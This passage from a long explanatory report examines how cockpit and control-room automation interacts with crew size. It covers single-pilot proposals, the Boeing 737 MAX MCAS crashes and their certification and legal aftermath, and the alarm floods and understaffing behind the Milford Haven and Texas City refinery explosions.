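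The researchers also expected development and training costs but no economic benefit, assuming that legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, contends that the idea is meant to stretch those limits. If so, any saving depends on a change in labour rules as much as on better automation.

In June 2025 EASA decided that it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners (AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, 2025). Before it reconsiders single-pilot cruising, EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups (AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its own research (*European regulator halts single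 pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, 2025).

The unions oppose both ideas. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) calls two pilots key to safe and secure flying. ALPA also argues that pilots sitting side by side coordinate through gestures as well as words, and that one can take over at once if the other falls ill. The unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but EASA's researchers independently reached similar conclusions about cross-checking and incapacitation.

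### Automatic landing

Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog for decades, but the crew still chooses the runway, sets up the approach and stays ready to take over. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that the FAA first approved in 2020 for a small propeller aircraft, can land without a pilot's help. It starts when someone presses a button or when it detects that the pilot is no longer responding. It then selects an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops the aircraft.

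Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. Two pilots were on board, and according to the operator they were conscious and chose to leave the system on. The flight showed that the system could complete an emergency landing, but not how it would perform with nobody able to intervene. The King Air is also a small aircraft and can use far more airports than a large jet.

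Airbus has demonstrated more of the same technology on a large aircraft. In a test pictured by FLYER, an A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands just above the controls. Such a demonstration shows that a machine can complete a normal flight. Regulators also need to know what it does after several faults at once, and they cannot learn that from a handful of successful flights.

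### Why the second pilot stayed

Speed gave exchanges a reason to remove people that airlines did not have. A specialist on the New York Stock Exchange added several seconds to a trade, and customers could go to a faster market. A second pilot does not make the flight any longer, so an airline that removes one saves only wages and training. The following figures are assumptions that illustrate the scale:

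- A second pilot costs $250 per flight hour, and the aircraft carries 150 passengers.
- The cost per passenger is $250 ÷ 150, or about $1.67 an hour, which comes to $5 on a three-hour flight.
- If the flight costs $8,000 an hour to operate, the second pilot accounts for about 3% of that.

An airline that flies a million hours a year would still save $250 million, which is a real incentive. But passengers would hardly notice the difference in fares, and one accident could cost the airline far more than several years of savings.

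Regulation also pushed the two industries in opposite directions. The SEC withdrew protection from manual quotations, which made human traders a commercial handicap. European rules require two pilots on every airliner with jet engines and on any with more than nine passenger seats. *Single-pilot airline operations* points out that in the UK the requirement is in legislation, so the aviation regulator cannot simply waive it. A manufacturer must show that a smaller crew would be equally safe, but it has no fleet of single-pilot airliners to collect evidence from. The 1981 task force could examine millions of flights by two-person crews because smaller jets had been flying that way since the 1960s.

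The second pilot also does a different kind of job from the flight engineer, whose panel involved specific tasks that designers could automate one by one. The second pilot is partly a check on the first, and much of that work is noticing things that nobody listed in advance.

Pilots' bargaining power explains some of the delay in cutting cockpit crews, but probably not why the cuts stopped at two. Their threat to ground airlines helped bring about the 1981 inquiry, but they lost the argument over the third crew member once regulators accepted the evidence that two could fly safely. Their case for keeping the second pilot is stronger now because comparable evidence for flying with one is missing.

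The effect of liability and public trust is harder to measure. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the Flash Crash, and Knight Capital bore most of its own loss, but nobody can reverse an air crash. McLucas and colleagues argued that airlines and manufacturers would not knowingly cut a crew below a safe size, because accidents would drive away passengers and reduce aircraft sales. They added that executives and their families fly on the same aircraft. This supports the view that customers can make safety commercially worthwhile, but only for risks the company recognises. Two pilots can check automation only if they know it is there, and Boeing had not told 737 MAX crews about MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down.

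## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation the pilots had not been told about

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017, and two of them later crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to know that it existed.

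### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned casings. These tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, which made the aircraft harder to handle safely near a stall. Boeing made some changes to the aircraft's shape and added MCAS to counteract the tendency, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 review by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

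MCAS moved the *stabiliser*, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots "trim" an aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column. MCAS trimmed the aircraft automatically when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, then moved it back once the angle had fallen.

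The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. When MCAS pushed the nose down, pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A broken sensor could therefore make MCAS repeat this indefinitely.

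Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The first version worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, to meet FAA requirements for handling near a stall, and raised the maximum to about 2.5 degrees. That limit applied to each activation, so two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser 5 degrees. Citigroup's trading controls had a similar gap in 2022, when they limited each stock in a basket but not the total.

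### The response Boeing assumed

Before regulators approve an airliner, its manufacturer has to list the ways each system can fail and rate the consequences. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training pilots need. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and means that the failure might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. Because no single failure is supposed to cause a catastrophe, a higher rating would have made using one sensor very hard to justify.

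The "major" rating depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do. The NTSB identified four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, for example by trimming.
- They would carry out any emergency procedure that their training had taught them to perform from memory.

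Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. Separate guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Boeing's test pilots checked the rating in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the engineers did not simulate the broken sensor that might set MCAS off, so the pilots experienced none of the other warnings such a failure would cause. They knew they were taking part in a test and had one problem to solve.

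Even under those conditions, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in November 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, found the test result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. It found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with the FAA, airlines or pilots, though Boeing was not required to do so.

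The difference between reacting in four seconds and in ten mattered more after a 2016 change let MCAS move the stabiliser further. On the accident flights, MCAS moved it roughly a quarter of a degree a second, so a full movement took nine or ten seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have stopped it after about one degree, while one who took ten would have had to undo the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots repeated the simulator check after the change and kept the "major" rating, but its engineers did not redo their analysis of single and multiple failures.

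Boeing's reasoning was circular. It gave the failure a mild rating because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. That rating then allowed a design with one sensor and no special training, which made such a response less likely. Boeing also withheld information about MCAS that pilots needed to respond this way.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft had malfunctioned the day before it crashed. A mechanic in Denpasar had fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor, which read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the two *cutout switches* that cut electric power to the stabiliser. The captain turned the power off, then on again, and the problem returned almost at once. He turned the power off again, and the crew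 adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain reported several warnings to maintenance staff but didn't mention the moving stabiliser or the switches. The next morning's crew therefore didn't know the most useful thing anyone had learned about the fault.

As Flight 610 left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. His speed and altitude displays read lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and later for its speed, so the crew appear to have been dealing with unreliable instruments. Then they retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds.

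The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which switched MCAS off, though they had no way of knowing that. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS switched back on. Over the next six minutes, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots fully countered all but the last few movements, which they only partly corrected.

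The right procedure was the *runaway stabiliser* checklist, in which pilots hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway. But the stabiliser stopped moving whenever they trimmed against it, then started again, so their corrections would have seemed to work. The shaking column and conflicting speeds also pointed to other checklists. The crew on the previous day had gone through three checklists.

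Another alert, "AOA Disagree", might have helped. Boeing had designed it to appear when the two sensors gave different readings, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display and was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

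### Ethiopian Airlines 302

By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and regulators had ordered the airlines to give pilots instructions. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that the order did not include formal training.

Shortly after Flight 302 took off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's control column started shaking, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general caution light came on. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly corrected this. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. He countered it but did not bring the aircraft fully back into trim.

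The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them. This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim they would normally have used to bring the nose up. With the stabiliser still in a nose-down position, they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. They could now move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside each pilot's seat. This wheel becomes very hard to turn at high speed, and the engines were still near take-off power.

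About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up adjustments by electric trim, so the crew had probably turned its power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft dived, crashing about six minutes after takeoff.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
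| Length of first MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's response | Trimmed, then used the cutout switches | Trimmed more than 20 times | Trimmed, used the cutout switches, then apparently restored power |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed 13 minutes after take-off | Crashed 6 minutes after take-off |

### Whether the crews could have recovered

Boeing argued that it could leave MCAS out of the manual because pilots did not need to know about it. The cutout switches stop the stabiliser whatever is moving it, so a pilot could treat a false activation like any other runaway. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for the omission were still valid. The flight from Denpasar partly supports Boeing's argument, because its crew landed safely without having heard of MCAS. But they had help from a third person who was free to watch. Unions had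 claimed this advantage for larger crews in 1981, and neither crew had it on the flights that crashed.

Investigators agreed that MCAS contributed to both accidents but differed over the importance of other causes. The Indonesian final report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The investigators saw Boeing as the catalyst but thought the crash also required other failures. These included the faulty sensor and weaknesses in pilot training (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). The mechanic who fitted the sensor supplied test photographs that turned out to show a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had refurbished the sensor. Yet the head of the Indonesian investigation, quoted by The Phnom Penh Post, defended the airline's staff and said "everything points back to the manufacturer".

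The dispute over Flight 302 was sharper, and both the NTSB and the French investigators asked for changes to Ethiopia's draft report (BEA, 2023). The NTSB concluded that a bird had probably knocked the vane off the sensor, and complained that the final report omitted the evidence. It also thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French investigators agreed about MCAS but wanted a fuller account of what the pilots did before it activated. The pilots had left the engines at high power, which later made the trim wheel harder to turn.

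A failure can be recoverable in principle and still defeat many crews. The risk depends on both parts of this product:

*chance of a crash on a flight = chance of a false activation × chance that the crew does not recover*

Suppose a false activation occurs once in a million flights. If one crew in 100 fails to recover, there will be one crash per 100 million flights; if two in three fail, there will be one per 1.5 million. Two of the three crews described here failed. Three flights are far too few to establish a rate, but they cast serious doubt on a design that relied on nearly every crew succeeding.

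The captains of the two lost aircraft had each flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s, but Flight 302's first officer had only 207. Airlines everywhere employ pilots like him, and manufacturers have to design for them too. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the certification assumptions and what crews experienced when several alarms sounded at once.

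Telling the pilots about MCAS would probably have helped the Lion Air crew more than anything else short of a redesign. The second crash shows that information alone was not enough. The Ethiopian crew identified the switches but had to carry out an unfamiliar recovery at high speed with the aircraft already out of trim. They needed simulator practice, and Boeing had spent years trying to avoid a requirement for it.

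### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. An airline that already flew the previous 737 could save money if its pilots were able to move to the MAX with a short computer course. It would not have to take them off flights for simulator sessions or find simulators, which were scarce. Boeing therefore made "Level B" training, which requires no simulator, a design objective. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure followed the consequences through company records:

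| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2011 | Boeing agrees to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per MAX if the FAA requires simulator training. |
| 2013 | Managers reject an additional computer-based speed indicator, partly because it might lead to simulator training. |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". |
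| July 2014 | Boeing announces that 737 pilots will not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decides. |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the enlarged MCAS. Hours later, the FAA agrees to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. |
| August 2016 | The FAA provisionally approves Level B training, which it expects to take about two hours. |
| 2017 | Some foreign airlines ask about simulator training, and Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talks at least one out of it. |

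Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the price cut could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. This gave managers a large financial reason to avoid any feature that pilots would have to learn about, which made it awkward to treat MCAS as a significant new system, although the contract did not require Boeing to hide anything.

The FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual did not know that the company had just made it more powerful. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The chief technical pilot later boasted in a message that he had saved the company a great deal of money by opposing simulator training, but in 2022 a jury acquitted him of defrauding Boeing's customers. The records leave little doubt about the commercial pressure, but they don't establish that anyone knowingly chose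 to risk a crash.

Boeing's chief project engineer also lacked information. He approved the larger MCAS, but told committee staff that he had not known it depended on one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced the "catastrophic" simulator result. He relied on engineers who did not report to him.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, called *authorised representatives*, check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its rules. They know the aircraft better than most government inspectors, but they depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

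In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed them. The committee found no sign that these concerns had reached the FAA. It also found that four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator result and did not report it. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

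After the second crash, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign regulators to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA had too little awareness of MCAS and too limited a role to assess Boeing's work properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The report also criticised the FAA for assigning too few specialists, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

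Delegation can work if the regulator knows which systems deserve its attention, so it did not cause the failure by itself. The FAA relied on Boeing to describe what was new, and Boeing presented MCAS as a small extension of an older system and did not classify it as critical to safety. That gave the FAA less reason to look at it closely.

### The months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had a chance to prevent the second crash. In early November 2018, both sent pilots instructions for responding to a faulty sensor, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

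In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing changed the software. The FAA evidently expected pilots following the new instructions to keep passengers safe in the meantime, although one crew had already failed to respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing also argued for Level A training on the revised MCAS, meaning pilots would only have to read printed material. On 1 March 2019 the FAA warned that this might not be enough. Flight 302 crashed nine days later. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

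### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS in several ways:

- The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

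The first change, comparing the two sensors, would have kept MCAS off in both accidents, because the sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees in one and 59 degrees in the other. Two sensors are not enough to determine which one is wrong. Process plants often solve this problem by adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote. Switching MCAS off is still sensible, because the aircraft can fly safely without it. The other two changes limit the damage if the comparison fails.

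Boeing also restored the "AOA Disagree" alert, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. The aircraft already had the second sensor, so the missing protection required no new invention or expensive component.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and a manager who puts improper pressure on them can face a penalty. The law also required the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, as the NTSB had recommended in 2019.

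Another provision required new airliner designs to have a modern system that helps crews prioritise alerts. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner without one, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding it to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. When two later versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in 2022. Congress also had to weigh the cost of changing an old design, but it did so openly and required Boeing to make other safety improvements to the whole fleet.

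### The cost to Boeing

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it about $18.6 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. That is nearly 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest under the training clause, though the comparison leaves out the sales to other customers that Boeing gained by avoiding simulator training.

The criminal case cost Boeing much less. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, then agreed not to prosecute if it paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of that money was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. In January 2024, two days before the agreement expired, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company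 said it would plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal.

In 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a second $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The fund averages about $1.3 million for each person who died. The two criminal fines together are less than 3% of Boeing's estimate of the grounding's cost.

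Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable. On 31 March 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, which dozens of families had challenged. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court rejected an earlier challenge as premature and then this one as too late. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal and that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes.

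Civil claims continue. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on Flight 302 (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Seven years after the crash, Boeing is also still in arbitration over its insurance coverage.

### Whether the market punished Boeing

A loss of this size is evidence that dangerous automation can be very expensive for its manufacturer. But most of the loss came from the grounding that regulators ordered after the second crash, not from customers refusing to buy the aircraft. Airlines had continued to fly the MAX after the first crash, and some placed large new orders once it returned to service. They had few alternatives, because Airbus was the only other major supplier and had a backlog of several years.

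Before the crashes, buyers had rewarded Boeing for minimizing pilot training. Southwest negotiated a discount that would apply if its pilots needed more training, but it could not have negotiated over MCAS without knowing what the system did. The foreign airlines that asked for simulator training in 2017 are a partial exception. They wanted to pay for better-prepared pilots, as the more optimistic view of competition predicts, but Boeing discouraged them.

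The MAX therefore supports a limited version of that view. Customers and insurers can put a price on uncontrollable automation only if they know about it, and Boeing controlled most of the information. The threat of a multibillion-dollar loss should still have made Boeing's managers cautious, as the risk of bankruptcy should have at Knight Capital. It did not, because the people who approved MCAS did not expect it to cause a crash, whereas the cost of simulator training was already written into a contract.

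## Plant control rooms: fewer operators, more loops and too many alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have no general equivalent of aviation's two-pilot rule, so their owners have been freer to give one operator more equipment to run. In March 2005, a single operator at BP's refinery in Texas City was running three process units from a control room while restarting part of one. A tower overflowed without his knowledge, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Two operators at a Welsh refinery had the opposite problem in 1994, when they received far more alarms than they could read.

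### How a control loop works

A *control loop* measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts the equipment to reduce the difference. Suppose an engineer wants a tank to stay half full while liquid flows in at a varying rate. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with the target of 50% (the *set point*), and a valve at the bottom lets out more or less liquid. The controller might follow this rule:

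*valve opening = 40% + 2 × (level − 50)*

At a level of 50, the valve is 40% open. If more liquid flows in and the level rises to 53, the controller opens the valve to 46%. If the outflow then matches the new inflow, the level stays at 53 instead of returning to the set point. Engineers therefore add a second term, which keeps opening the valve as long as the level is too high, and often a third, which responds to how fast the level is changing. All three terms together make up *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control.

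The operator can change the set point or switch the loop to manual, but does not approve each movement of the valve. This is called supervisory control, and it depends on an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 45 when the tank is at 90, the controller will close the valve and make the problem worse.

### From panels to screens

Plants first automated loops one at a time, with controllers mounted near the valves and often driven by compressed air. Later they brought the signals to a central control room, where each loop had its own instrument on a long panel. An operator could see hundreds of readings at once, but every new loop needed more hardware and wall space.

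In 1975 Honeywell and the Japanese company Yokogawa each introduced a *distributed control system*, which spreads the loops among many small computers and connects them to shared screens. Adding a loop to a screen cost much less than extending a panel, and one person could reach the controls for any part of the plant from a chair. But the operator could no longer see everything at once, because a screen shows one page at a time.

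Companies then automated the choice of set points. Yokogawa (2022) describes *advanced process control* as a mathematical model that predicts how a process will respond and sends new set points to the PID loops in real time. This makes the plant more profitable by letting it run closer to a limit. Suppose a product may contain at most 1% of an impurity, and removing more of it takes energy. If the impurity level swings by 0.4 percentage points either way, the plant has to aim for 0.6%. If the model cuts the swings to 0.1 points, the plant can aim for 0.9% and save energy.

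Each step left the operator with less to do on a normal day, which gave managers a reason to assign more loops to each person. But during a process upset, many loops can go wrong together, and the operator has to take over several at once.

Digital control also made alarms much easier to add. On a panel, an alarm needed wiring and a labelled lamp, so someone had to decide whether it was worth having. On a distributed control system, an engineer can add one by typing a number. If 500 measurements each have four alarms (very high, high, low and very low), the operator has 2,000 possible alarms. Each may look sensible by itself, and engineers risk blame after an accident for leaving one out but not for adding one too many.

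### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and operators spent several hours trying to stabilise the plant. Liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel overfilled, and liquid reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded, injuring 26 people and causing about £48 million of damage.

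In the last 11 minutes, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or one every 4.8 seconds each if they split them equally. If an alarm takes 30 seconds to understand, the pair could have dealt with 44 of them. They could not use the alarms' priorities to choose which 44, because the system classed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority.

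The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, found that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective and that the screens gave no proper overview of the process. It also criticised poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting down would have lost production but given the operators more time. Somebody had to decide to do it, though, and the operators were busy with alarms.

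### Target rates for alarms

After Milford Haven, engineers started to treat the operator's attention as something with a limited capacity. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems, known as EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation followed with a US standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Its approximate targets apply to each operator's position:

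| Measure | Target | Most an operator can manage |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 150 | 300 |
| Alarms per hour, on average | 6 | 12 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes, on average | 1 | 2 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% | – |

More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes counts as an *alarm flood*. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125.

To meet the targets, a plant reviews its alarms one by one. For each, the reviewers ask what the operator should do, how long they have to do it, and what happens if nobody responds. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal belongs in a log instead. The answers also determine each alarm's priority, and the standard suggests putting only about 5% of alarms in the highest class.

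Some repeated alarms are easy to prevent. If a tank's alarm is set at 80% and the level ripples between 79.9% and 80.1%, the alarm can sound several times a minute. Engineers can require the level to fall to 78% before the alarm can sound again. Alarm floods are harder to prevent, because one failed pump can trigger dozens of genuine alarms downstream. The system then has to suppress those downstream alarms, and a mistake in that logic could hide a second fault.

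Many plants have missed the targets by a wide margin. Matrikon, a company that sold alarm-management software, reported averages of about 1,200 alarms a day per operator in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. These figures circulated widely among engineers in the 2000s but are a poor guide to plants today. Matrikon had an interest in making the problem look serious, and the plants that hired it probably had worse alarm problems than most. A daily average can also hide dangerous bursts of alarms. An operator who receives 150 alarms in a day meets the target even if 100 of them arrive within ten minutes.

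### Texas City, 2005

The operator received too little warning before the BP explosion, so a lower alarm rate would not have prevented it. On the morning of 23 March 2005, BP was restarting a 170-foot tower that separated lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. Operators had misunderstood an instruction about where to send the heavier liquid, and the valve that should have let it out was closed. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours while none came out.

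The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructed the information available to the board operator, the person at the control screens:

| Source of information | What the operator had | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor, 16 minutes before the explosion | A reading of 78%, or about 7.9 feet, and falling | The level was 158 feet |
| First high-level alarm | Active since the night shift, which had acknowledged it | Crews routinely filled the tower past this point during start-ups, so the alarm gave no new information |
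| Second high-level alarm | Silence | The alarm had failed |
| Glass gauge on the tower | No usable reading | The glass was dirty |
| Flow readings | Flow in on one screen, flow out on another | The system did not calculate the difference |

The level sensor covered only the bottom of the tower and worked by measuring the liquid's buoyancy. Once the liquid submerged it, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its height. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the reading fell while the tower filled. Technicians had also miscalibrated the sensor because they used data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The false reading was especially convincing because the operator expected the level to drop at this stage and the second alarm had not sounded.

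Comparing the two flows offered a check that did not depend on the level sensor, since a tower that takes in liquid and releases none must be filling. The control system at Milford Haven had also lacked this comparison, known as a *material balance*. In 1997 the UK regulator had recommended that control screens show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a material balance, but Texas City's screens still had neither in 2005.

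When liquid reached the top of the tower, it ran into a pipe and built up enough pressure to open the relief valves. The valves released the liquid into an old drum and stack with no flare to burn it safely. Liquid shot out of the top of the stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. The tower had no automatic device to stop the flow when the level got too high.

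### One operator for three units

Until 1999, two board operators shared the work on two of the three units. BP then gave both units to one operator, and later added the third. By BP's own assessment, running all three in normal conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift.

A start-up requires much more manual control. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites research that found operators' workload more than doubled during a plant upset. If only a third of this operator's work had doubled, he would have had 70 minutes of work in each hour. The one-third share is an assumption, but almost any increase would have used up his spare time.

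Reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for start-ups, and a supervisor repeated the request five months before the explosion. BP brought in a second person only for certain parts of a start-up. On the day of the explosion, the supervisor who knew the unit left because of a family emergency, and the two technicians who could have replaced him were working elsewhere. The board operator was on his 29th consecutive 12-hour shift and had been sleeping about an hour and a half less than usual each night, for a total of more than 43 hours of lost sleep.

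A 1994 review for Amoco, which then owned the Texas City refinery, estimated that cutting staff by 18% there and at another site would save $22–33 million. A 31% cut would save $42–61 million. The review acknowledged that this would leave enough people for normal operation but none to spare for peaks in workload. After BP merged with Amoco in 1999, it cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25%. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to eight. The department asked for simulators, on which operators could have practised start-ups, but managers objected to the cost.

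In 2004 the refinery's managers wrote that they were choosing to rely on people and procedures wherever possible instead of buying new equipment. But BP was cutting both training and staff. The choice might have been defensible if the managers had also paid for enough well-trained people.

BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. A spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not named them as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. On staffing, though, the Board's case is stronger than BP's. The merged job was a direct result of cost-cutting, and BP's own reviews had identified the risk. No single cut explains the explosion, and a second operator would have seen the same false level. But that person could have compared the flows, or asked why the pressure kept rising sharply, while the first ran the other units.

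The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, about 25 times the highest estimate of savings from the 1994 review. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also fined BP $21 million, its largest fine until then. The comparison benefits from hindsight, because savings recur and most understaffed plants don't explode in a given year. A manager judged on this year's budget could expect to show the savings and would probably not see the loss. After the explosion, the head of training wrote that the same money could have bought several simulators for every unit in the refinery.

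The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which can't issue fines, made 26 recommendations. One asked OSHA to make companies assess the safety effects of mergers, job cuts and budget cuts (U.S. Chemical Safety Board). The board had closed 25 by April 2025, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

### AI that moves the valves

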